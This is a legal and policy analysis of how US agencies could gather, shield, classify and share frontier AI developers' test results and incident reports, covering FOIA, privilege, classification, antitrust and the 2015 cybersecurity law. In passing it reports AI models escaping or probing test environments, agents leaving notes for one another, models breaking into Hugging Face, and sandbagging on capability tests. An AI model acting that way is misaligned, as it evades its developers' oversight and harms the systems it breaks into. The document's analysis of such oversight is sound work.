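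The first release, from the science office, was 132 pages long and almost entirely redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, but on 30 October ONCD, writing for all four agencies, withheld all 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

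Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the records:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved "trusted partners" | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

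Exemption 1 covers classified records, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for its Exemption 3 claim. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

The government's claims for withholding the framework itself look vulnerable. In August, an unnamed White House official reportedly acknowledged that the framework was not classified, so the government will have to explain its use of Exemption 1. Exemption 5 also fits poorly, because it protects communications within the government, and officials had already gone through the framework with the companies.

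The government has a better case for withholding the partners' names. It told Protect Democracy that the names came from confidential customer lists, and the Boeing ruling protects a company's information even when it appears in a message an agency wrote. But the decision to approve a partner was the government's own, much like the Federal Reserve's decision to make a loan. A judge might order ONCD to release the parts of the messages that describe how it made those decisions.

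The case gives developers some reassurance. The administration will not release its own seven-page framework, so it would probably also resist releasing a company's test results.

### Disclosures that FOIA does not prevent

A FOIA exemption only lets an agency refuse a public request. It does not keep a document secret in any other situation.

An employee can leak a developer's answers, and prosecuting the employee would not make them secret again. Hackers can also steal them. In January 2024, hackers broke into a federal online system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their own weaknesses. Investigators found no evidence that the hackers had copied the files but could not rule out that someone had seen them. A collection of the six developers' worst test results would be an equally attractive target, so BIS should decide where to store the answers before asking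 for them.

BIS also could not cite Exemption 4 to refuse a congressional committee's demand for the answers, because FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress.

Someone who sues a developer can demand the company's copy of its answers to the government through discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other. An exemption from FOIA does not excuse the company from handing them over. A judge can limit who sees the answers and seal them, but may later unseal them if they become important at trial. For a developer facing lawsuits over harm its models have caused, disclosure through discovery may be a greater risk than disclosure under FOIA.

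#### Losing legal privilege

After a serious incident, a company's lawyers often direct the investigation and write the report. Attorney-client privilege normally lets the company withhold confidential legal advice from its opponents in court. If the company voluntarily gives that advice to an agency, it usually loses the privilege against everyone else too.

Companies have asked courts to recognise "selective waiver", which would let them show a privileged document to the government while keeping it from private opponents. The Eighth Circuit, an appeals court in the Midwest, accepted the idea in 1978. Most other appeals courts that have considered it have refused, including the Ninth Circuit in 2012, and a confidentiality agreement with the agency generally makes no difference. The committee that drafted a 2008 federal rule on waiver considered including selective waiver but left it out.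 Under that rule, however, handing over one document exposes other privileged documents on the same subject only if the company acted intentionally and fairness requires a court to consider them together.

A company that hands over a privileged document under compulsion, after objecting, has a stronger claim to keep the privilege than one that hands it over voluntarily. A letter from the official requesting voluntary disclosure therefore carries a risk of waiver that a compulsory survey mostly avoids. Under the 2002 Act, submitting protected infrastructure information does not waive privilege, which is another reason to use that programme where it fits.

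Officials can avoid most problems with attorney-client privilege by asking developers for facts. The privilege protects what a client told its lawyer, but not the underlying events, so a developer can report that a model reached an outside server on 9 July without sending its lawyers' view of who is liable. The request's covering letter should ask companies not to include legal advice.

### Candour and the public's interest

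The best argument for secrecy is that companies volunteer more information when they expect it to stay private. The nuclear institute in *Critical Mass* could have stopped sharing its reports if the regulator had published them. An AI developer could likewise stop answering letters that it has no legal duty to answer.

However, the Boeing case shows that secrecy can keep the public from checking a regulator's judgment. Boeing had misled the FAA about the software involved in both crashes, and a company employee later wrote of having "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". People outside the agency therefore had good reason to want to check its second judgment. The court could not weigh that interest, because Exemption 4 does not balance secrecy against public safety. *Narrowing FOIA’s Exemption for Business Secrets*, a law review article, gives other examples of affected safety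 information, including data on new drugs and workplace injuries.

Much of the public's interest is in what the government learned and how it responded, and reporting this need not reveal a company's methods. BIS already publishes overall findings from some of its industry surveys. It could report, for example, that most developers had an unreleased model that passed a certain hacking test, and that CAISI had checked two of the results. With only six companies, readers might guess which developer a finding referred to, so BIS would have to word the report carefully.

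The government could also publish more about its own tests. El-Mallawany cites an August 2026 essay by Jake Taylor, CAISI's founding director, who argued that the benefits of trusted, independent testing standards outweigh any risk from disclosing them. His argument is persuasive for the rules and procedures of a review, which the companies under review have already seen, but it goes too far for test questions that a developer could train its model to pass or that would help someone build a weapon.

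### How the twenty answers would fare

If the six developers voluntarily answered a government letter that promised confidentiality, and a reporter then requested all their answers, Exemption 4 would largely determine what the government had to release.

| Record | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools used in a hacking test | Withheld | A rival could copy the method |
| Best score of an unreleased model | Withheld | It shows rivals how far the developer has got |
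| Planned dates for the next training run | Withheld | Companies closely guard such plans |
| Account of an incident that outsiders have partly described | Contestable | The published facts are no longer secret, but the rest may be |
| Whether safeguards were on during a test | Contestable | The developer may struggle to explain the harm |
| CAISI's own score for a model | Contestable | CAISI produced it, so the developer may not have supplied it |
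| Result that the developer has already published | Released | It is not confidential |
| The twenty questions and the list of companies asked | Released | The agency wrote them |

If BIS ran a survey under section 705 instead, it would probably withhold all the companies' answers under Exemption 3, apart from anything already public. Details that could help someone build a weapon might also be classified.

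The official can settle some of the contestable cases in advance by dividing the questionnaire in two. The first part would cover facts that the public could safely know, such as whether the company tests models before its own employees use them, and the agency would state there that it will publish the answers. Developers could not then claim to have expected privacy. In the second part, the agency would promise confidentiality and ask for the scores, methods and incidents. A company might give bland answers in the first part, but it would have less reason to do so in the second.

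## Deciding whether to classify the information

A FOIA exemption lets an agency turn down a reporter's request for a document. Classification also stops officials from showing the document to anyone without both a security clearance and a need to know. The government can't classify everything a company tells it, and officials find it hard to act on what they do classify, even though classification may seem the safest way to treat information such as an account of how a model helped to design a weapon.

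### When the government can classify a company's information

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs most classification. An official with classification authority may use it only if

- the government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it;
- the information falls into one of eight categories, which include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security;
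- its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, in a way the official can describe.

The expected damage sets the level. "Confidential" covers damage, "Secret" serious damage and "Top Secret" exceptionally grave damage.

Many dangerous-capability results would meet the last two conditions. The obstacle is the condition about ownership and control, because a developer that tests its own model for its own purposes owns the result. BIS could argue that it can classify a company's survey answers because the company writes them for the government. Even if that is right, the order gives BIS no power over what the company does with records it made before the survey.

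If a developer tests a model under a government contract, however, for example with the Defense Department, officials can classify the results from the start. Under the order, a contractor that believes its work needs to be classified must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

BIS might also classify the six sets of answers together, even if it couldn't classify any one of them alone. The order allows this if the combination reveals something new that meets the usual conditions, for example that no American developer's safeguards withstand a particular attack.

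Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and they may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. If they have significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified, they should leave it unclassified, although nobody can enforce that last rule in court.

### Two statutes that reach private work

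Congress made an exception for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. As Mark and Scher explain, the definition applies no matter who produced the data. A university physicist can create Restricted Data without any official deciding to classify it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". Anyone who passes it on with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can be sentenced to life in prison.

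The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any technology, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner of patents must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year, and the commissioner can renew it for as long as the agency thinks necessary. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years, but one who obeys can claim compensation.

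Roughly 6,000 invention secrecy orders have been in force in recent years. In 1978 the government imposed orders on two cryptographic inventions, one by a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew both within months after the inventors protested.

Neither statute would cover most of the twenty answers. A hacking score has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and developers don't patent test results. A developer with a patentable test method can also avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent.

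### When a model's answer may be Restricted Data

A developer has to ask its model questions about weapon design to find out whether the model could help design a nuclear weapon. A correct answer could be Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act even if the model derived it from published physics, because the Act's definition covers "all data" on the design of atomic weapons and does not require a human author. No court appears to have decided whether a model's output meets that definition.

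Prosecutors would be unlikely to charge a company that ran such a test in good faith, because the serious offences require intent, or at least reason to believe that the disclosure will injure the United States or benefit another country. The company would still have to decide whether it could store the transcript on ordinary servers, send it to outside testers or show it to a foreign employee. It also couldn't reliably score the test, because engineers without clearances don't know which answers are right, and an official who confirms one may be revealing a secret.

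The practical solution is for cleared government specialists to run the test and give the company a less sensitive account of their findings. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024. It also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs in a form the company's technical staff could use to build a filter for nuclear conversations.

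Biology and chemistry have no equivalent of Restricted Data. Officials can classify a model's answer about a pathogen only under the ordinary conditions, so a developer's private biological tests normally stay outside the classification system. This leaves more room for open work. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a benchmark for judging models' chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). (CAISSI is the article's abbreviation for CAISI.) The NSA's benchmark for cyber capabilities, by contrast, is classified.

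### One score, before and after the NSA's test

Suppose a developer's unreleased model completes 70 of 100 tasks in the developer's own hacking test. The developer then submits the model under the June order's voluntary scheme, and the NSA runs its classified benchmark on it. The NSA can classify the benchmark score, for example as Secret, because the government produced it, while the developer's score of 70 remains unclassified.

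| Who wants to know | The company's score | The NSA's score |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's cleared staff | Yes | If the NSA decides they need it |
| The developer's other engineers | Yes, under company rules | No |
| CAISI and other agencies | If the developer or another agency shares it | Cleared staff who need it |
| Members of Congress | If the developer or an agency shares it | Usually only members of the relevant committees |
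| State officials | If the developer shares it | Rarely, since few have clearances |
| British government testers | If the developer shares it | Cleared staff, if the NSA approves release to Britain |
| Hospitals at risk | If the developer warns them | Normally only an unclassified warning |
| Outside researchers | If the developer publishes it | No |

Members of Congress don't need clearances, but most of their staff do, and the executive branch has a lot of control over which members it briefs.

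The restriction on the developer's own engineers may do the most harm. Under the June order, as the White House published it, officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". An engineer who learns that the model crossed the threshold, but not which tasks it completed, doesn't know which safeguard to strengthen. Security clearances are normally for US citizens, so a company may have to keep the details from a noncitizen engineer who built the safeguard. A manager might also be unable to tell customers why a launch is late.

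In return, the developer gets stronger protection for whatever the NSA's report reveals about its model. The report has to stay on secure systems, and FOIA's exemption for classified records covers it. An employee who leaks it could face ten years in prison under the Espionage Act, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. The report stays classified even if it leaks. Mark and Scher point out, though, that agencies often discipline leakers internally instead of prosecuting them, because a trial can expose more secrets.

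The order's one provision for emergencies allows an agency head to disclose classified information to people without clearances when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. That would help a hospital under attack, but probably not one that needs three months to replace vulnerable software.

The choice of tester therefore affects who can use the result. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the leading models properly. That is doubtful for many tests, since CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations. If CAISI can run a suitable test without classified material, the official should ask it to, because more people will be able to act on the result.

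### Who knows the rules of the 2026 review

Secrecy also affects developers that have never submitted a model. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director did not identify the companies taking part in the review. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei adds that it is not entirely clear why officials keep this oversight quiet. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reports that technology companies were already worried about government secrecy in July, and describes an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies.

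Some of this secrecy is unrelated to classification, since the framework that the administration chose not to publish in August was reportedly unclassified. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials went through it.

Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that the arrangement could entrench closed models that customers see as "government-approved". Companies working with open-weight models weren't sure whether they could submit one, or what would happen if they did. Being excluded might mean fewer obstacles for them, or it might send their customers to a larger rival.

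The 2009 order forbids classifying information to restrain competition, and nothing in these accounts shows that officials classified the benchmark for that reason. But small developers have to guess the threshold, which a large developer can estimate by submitting several models.

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. If they were public, developers could train their models to pass them, and foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks worry the NSA. The case for keeping the threshold secret is weaker. The NSA could publish a general description, such as "can take over a typical company network without human help", and keep the tasks and scores classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for relying on "verifiable evidence" instead of faith in institutions, and publishing a description would go some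 way towards that.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

Cryptography keeps online payments and private messages secure. According to VandeHei, in the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began privately telling the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break cryptography. The administration asked them to pause. VandeHei was unsure whether every company complied, but two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026).

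The public learned of this on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported a joint statement in which the NSA and two other federal offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

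Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

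The joint statement does not mention classification, and the government would have struggled to classify discoveries that private researchers had made for their own employers. The government still got the information, apparently without a survey or a subpoena, because the companies wanted it to act. This strongly supports voluntary disclosure, at least where a developer has found a danger to everyone rather than a fault in its own conduct.

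But the information stayed secret for months, and people who ran vulnerable systems and hadn't been told had no reason to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved up their own switch to the newer standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Other organisations may take much longer, so a warning in September might have helped them a lot. The delay had some justification, since attackers could have learned where to look from an early announcement before officials had advice to offer.

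#### The NSA's proposed rules

The NSA is now considering tighter control, according to the Reuters report. People in the AI industry might need clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The NSA can require a clearance from anyone who sees its secrets or does classified work for it, but Executive Order 13526 doesn't let it require one from a mathematician who works only for a private company. To require one, the government would need the company's agreement or some other legal power. Export controls might cover part of the work, since they can restrict what foreign employees see, but they would be hard to apply to mathematics that a company is free to publish.

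A Reuters source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. That could happen lawfully if they had done the work for the NSA, or if NSA staff developed it further and classified the result. Otherwise the government can't lawfully classify the work.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." By some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disagreed, saying the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

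Soghoian is probably right about the long run. A lead of a few months is still valuable if defenders use it to replace weak systems, but they can do that only if someone warns them. Pausing research while telling the public nothing would waste most of the lead.

### Could Congress classify AI research?

Mark and Scher examine the more ambitious idea of letting agencies classify dangerous AI research wherever it takes place, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons. They think the policy is sound but legally difficult.

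Secrecy has worked before. In 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But the physicists kept that secret voluntarily, and a bomb also needed scarce materials, whereas a rival that learns of an advance in AI may already have the computers to use it.

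No existing law lets an agency classify private AI research in general, so Congress would have to pass one. Courts would then treat an order against publishing as a prior restraint (a ban on speech before it happens) and presume it unconstitutional. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher take those words as the standard a ban on publishing AI research would have to meet.

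The government has won such a case at least once. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a trial judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, relying partly on the Atomic Energy Act. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

The government had less success restricting encryption. In the 1990s it required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A trial court and then a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that this requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

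Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that the government lacked hard evidence of AI's destructive power. It has more evidence now. A complete method for breaking a widely used encryption system would be a much better candidate for a ban than a general paper on training models. But a judge asked to ban publication of the December findings would read that the agencies themselves saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The government could answer that the weakness is harmless only while the method stays secret. That might justify an order covering the method, but it wouldn't justify one covering the existence of the weakness, let alone a whole field of research.

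A statute would therefore have the best chance of surviving a court challenge if it covered a short list of specific items, such as working weapon designs, and required a prompt court hearing for each order. A law that made frontier AI research secret from the moment it was created would probably be struck down.

### Clearances, summaries and review dates

Three milder reforms would make classified results more useful without restricting private research.

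Agencies could give security clearances to more of the developers' staff. The 1954 revision of the Atomic Energy Act set a precedent by opening some nuclear secrets to industry so that companies could develop civilian nuclear power. A cleared engineer could learn which tasks a model completed in the NSA's benchmark. Executive Order 13526 also lets anyone with authorised access challenge a classification they think improper and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies, but a small developer with no cleared staff can't use this process.

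Clearances can take many months, however, and the company usually needs secure premises. Most foreign employees would still be excluded, and a cleared engineer still couldn't explain the problem to an uncleared colleague. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit related writing for government review for the rest of their lives, which may deter researchers who like to publish. Clearing two or three people at each developer, including small ones, would be worthwhile, but it can't be the main remedy.

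Unclassified summaries would reach more people. The 2009 order already tells officials to move a small amount of classified material into a separate addendum, or to prepare an unclassified version, "whenever practicable", but it sets no deadline. The White House could require the NSA to send each developer an unclassified summary within, say, ten days of finishing a test, stating the type of capability, how serious it is and what to fix. The agencies' statement of 2 December shows that officials can warn people about a serious weakness without explaining how to exploit it.

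The order's usual secrecy periods are far too long for AI. If officials can't choose an earlier date or event for ending the secrecy, they mark the information for release after 10 years, or up to 25 if it is especially sensitive. Few people will still be using a 2026 model in 2036. But the order tells officials to look for an earlier date first, so under current law the NSA could mark a score for release six months after the model's launch, or once the companies involved have fixed the software it attacked. An annual renewal rule like the one for secret patents would add some pressure to release information, though many patent orders last a long time, which suggests that agencies renew them fairly easily.

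The official should start by leaving the twenty answers unclassified. If BIS collects them under section 705 of the DPA, that law already makes leaking them a crime and gives BIS a good argument against releasing them under FOIA. BIS can use the questionnaire to ask developers to put any weapon details in a separate annex and to call before sending anything about nuclear design. It can then ask a classification authority to review only the annexes, so that the engineers who have to fix the models can still read the rest.

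## Letting competing developers share information

An official who questions six developers separately gets six accounts, each from a company that knows only its own models. Some dangers are easier to recognise when the companies' engineers share what they have seen. OpenAI, on its own, could have dismissed the notes its agents left for one another in May 2026 as an oddity. If engineers at Anthropic and Meta had seen something similar, the three companies together might have spotted a pattern and warned the government earlier.

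Antitrust law makes the companies' lawyers wary of sharing information with competitors. It is rarely a problem when one developer reports to an agency, because the main federal rule applies to agreements between businesses, and a company that answers BIS by itself has made no agreement with a rival. The same is true if all six answer the same survey separately. The risk begins when they show one another their answers, and it is greatest when they agree to slow down or withhold a product.

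Antitrust law can also affect how much the government learns by examining models itself. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which several developers would give officials more than 30 days with a model before its release, but only if their competitors did too. Agreeing on a longer review would delay all of their products, and a court might see that as a cartel restricting supply.

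### How courts judge an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or limiting output, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. Courts judge nearly all other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, for example by leading to better products. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefits.

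Courts judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason unless it is part of a per se illegal agreement. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that even sharing prices does not always harm competition, and that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most. In 1921 the Court had ruled against hardwood mills that reported every sale to their trade association, with the price and the buyer's name, and then discussed future production at meetings. But four years later it allowed makers of maple flooring to pool average costs and figures on past sales.

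Later courts have refined the test. *Todd v. Exxon* (2001) concerned oil companies that shared detailed information about salaries. Sonia Sotomayor, then an appeals court judge, wrote that current data is more worrying than old data, specific data more than aggregated data, and private data more than public data.

Sharing a report that a safeguard failed carries much less antitrust risk than sharing a planned subscription price. A test score is harder to classify, because it is safety information from which rivals can also learn how capable the next product will be. Waiting a year to report an incident leaves little antitrust risk, but by then the model may no longer be in use. Removing names helps more, because an engineer can usually fix a flaw without knowing which competitor found it. But there are so few leading developers that readers may still guess the name. Courts are also more suspicious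 of exchanges in concentrated industries, because a handful of companies can coordinate easily.

Companies can't count on safety as an antitrust defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". But the engineers had agreed not to compete on price. Developers that share a better test still compete on everything else, and the test may improve their products, which courts count as a benefit under the rule of reason.

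### The guidance that agencies withdrew

Lawyers used to rely on two sets of guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. One, written for health care in the 1990s, described a "safety zone" for surveys. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute to each statistic, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew the health care guidance in 2023.

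The other was the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* of 2000. The agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024, saying they "no longer provide reliable guidance", as quoted in ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against withdrawal, according to Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026).

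The withdrawals did not change the Sherman Act, and frontier developers lost less from them than their complaints suggest. The 2000 guidelines protected most collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 per cent of a market. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants the agencies to restore that protection, but the six largest developers would almost certainly exceed the limit. Waiting three months to share incident reports would also make many of them useless. Developers mainly lost an official statement that collaboration between competitors is often beneficial, which an in-house lawyer could cite when approving a meeting.

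The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and had issued nothing on AI security by early August, according to Just Security. They could follow their 2014 joint statement, in which they said antitrust was no "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". A similar statement about AI incidents could be a page long. But it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and companies were still nervous enough after the 2014 statement that Congress passed a law the next year.

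### Asking the Justice Department first

Companies that want an answer about a particular plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter.

1. The companies describe what they propose to do and supply the relevant documents. They have to ask before they start.
2. The department's antitrust lawyers investigate, and may question customers and competitors.
3. The department states whether it currently intends to sue, or declines to give a view.
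4. It publishes the request and its reply. The supporting documents also become public unless the companies show good reason to keep them confidential.

In 2000 the US Department of Justice approved a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for electricity companies, to exchange information about cyber threats. The plan excluded discussion of prices. AI developers could propose a similar plan for sharing information about near misses, perhaps with an outside body that removes company names.

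The letter states only what the department intends to do, so a customer can still sue for treble damages (three times the loss). Reviews also often take months, according to Just Security, which is too slow when an engineer has just found a flaw. But in March 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They could make a similar promise for AI incidents without a new law.

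Developers could also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If companies notify the government of a joint research venture, courts must judge it under the rule of reason, and anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual damages. Felstead thinks a well-drafted safety collaboration could qualify. The Act suits a year-long testing project with a signed contract better than an urgent telephone call, and it does not cover agreements to restrict output.

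### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Section 708 of the DPA offers the strongest protection available without a new statute. It lets the government organise agreements between competitors to help provide for the national defence.

1. A Senate-confirmed official holding the President's delegated power finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to the national defence.
2. The official consults the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies, and gets the Attorney General's approval.
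3. The government announces meetings at least a week ahead, chairs them and keeps a full transcript. Interested outsiders can attend unless the subject is classified or another law keeps it secret.
4. The official certifies that the resulting agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose.
5. The agreement lasts up to five years and can be renewed, with the Attorney General and the FTC monitoring it.

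A company that follows the agreement has a defence against federal and similar state antitrust claims, including private lawsuits. It loses the defence if the other side proves that it acted in order to violate antitrust law. Section 708 will remain in force even if most of the DPA expires on 11 December, because Congress excluded it from the expiry clause.

Officials used section 708 during the pandemic, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted makers and distributors of medical supplies to coordinate. FEMA held a public meeting on 21 May 2020, and the agreement took effect on 17 August. At that pace, developers that first met on 7 December 2026 could have an agreement in early March. That would miss the official's 30-day deadline but would be faster than average PRA clearance.

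The official would still have to connect AI safety with national defence, as for a survey under section 705. The connection is easier to defend here because companies that have volunteered are unlikely to contest it, though a customer might. Preparing an agreement would also strengthen the case for the survey. If Commerce needs to know what the developers have found to decide whether an agreement is necessary, the twenty questions plainly help it administer the DPA.

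An agreement could cover more than information. With the Attorney General's approval, the developers could all promise to give CAISI 60 days with each new model, which they might be afraid to arrange on their own. An agreement would work poorly for a sudden incident unless the government had set it up beforehand.

### The 2015 cybersecurity law

Engineers who need to talk right away can sometimes rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Its antitrust exemption lets private companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", or help one another deal with a cybersecurity threat, as long as they do so for a cybersecurity purpose. They don't need to notify anyone first.

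The definitions determine how far this protection reaches.

- A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. Speech protected by the First Amendment does not count, and neither does merely breaking a consumer product's terms of service.
- A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused.
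- A defensive measure is something applied to a system to detect, prevent or reduce a known or suspected threat or vulnerability.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Act does not permit exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or "future competitive planning", so an engineer explaining an attack should leave out the launch date of the model involved.

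The Act also protects indicators that companies share with the government. Agencies must withhold them from FOIA requesters, and state public records laws don't apply. Sharing an indicator doesn't waive the company's trade secret protection or legal privilege. Agencies generally may not use an indicator to take enforcement action against the company's lawful activities, but they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. An ordinary letter from an official would give developers few of these protections.

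#### When a misaligned model counts as a threat

The 2015 Act never mentions AI, but it defines a threat by an action and its likely effect, and does not require a human attacker. A threat could therefore come from a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues something its developer did not intend. A description of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face should count as a cyber threat indicator, and developers could lawfully compare it with what their own models had done.

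The notes that OpenAI's agents left in May are a harder case. If the notes described a way out of the test environment, they identified a security vulnerability, but if they only contained tips for solving the assigned tasks, leaving them was odd behaviour with no obvious threat to a system. An engineer might not know which kind of notes they were until other developers had looked at them.

The definitions exclude much of what worries safety researchers. A model that deliberately performs badly on a test of its abilities deceives its developer without attacking a computer. A model that helps design a pathogen endangers people rather than information systems. It is unclear whether the definitions cover jailbreaks, because a prompt that extracts another customer's data defeats a security control, but one that produces weapon instructions defeats a safeguard meant to protect the outside world.

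Felstead sees "some merit" in reading the Act to cover relevant safety research but would rather have Congress amend it. Just Security concludes that the Act does not cover the current set of AI risks. That is about right for most dangers, but the Act does cover at least some break-ins by models. A cautious lawyer would therefore let developers share what a model did to a server, but not hold a general discussion of why the model did it.

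#### The expiry date

The Act has lapsed twice since September 2025. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported that the autumn stopgap funding bill extended the Act to 11 December 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave that date on 23 November. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the Act until 2035 through the annual defence bill. But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

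If the Act lapses again, it will still protect information that companies have already shared under it, but not new exchanges. If an engineer described an attack on 10 December and sent more details on 12 December, the exemption might not cover the second message. That message might still be lawful under the rule of reason, but the company's lawyers would have to decide whether it was.

### The request for a waiver

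In September 2026 the argument over safety cooperation became a public dispute about slowing AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for leading developers to coordinate a slower pace. He suggested that the government mediate, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting. The next day, an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

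On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, which would make subscriptions less valuable. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs want treble damages and an injunction. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. In their complaint, they rely on public statements and press reports, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

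The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. Executives can praise the same idea without committing to anything, and working together on safety does not prove that anyone slowed down. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. Lawyers may therefore advise executives not to ask for guidance in public, which would make it harder for the government to learn what the companies want to share.

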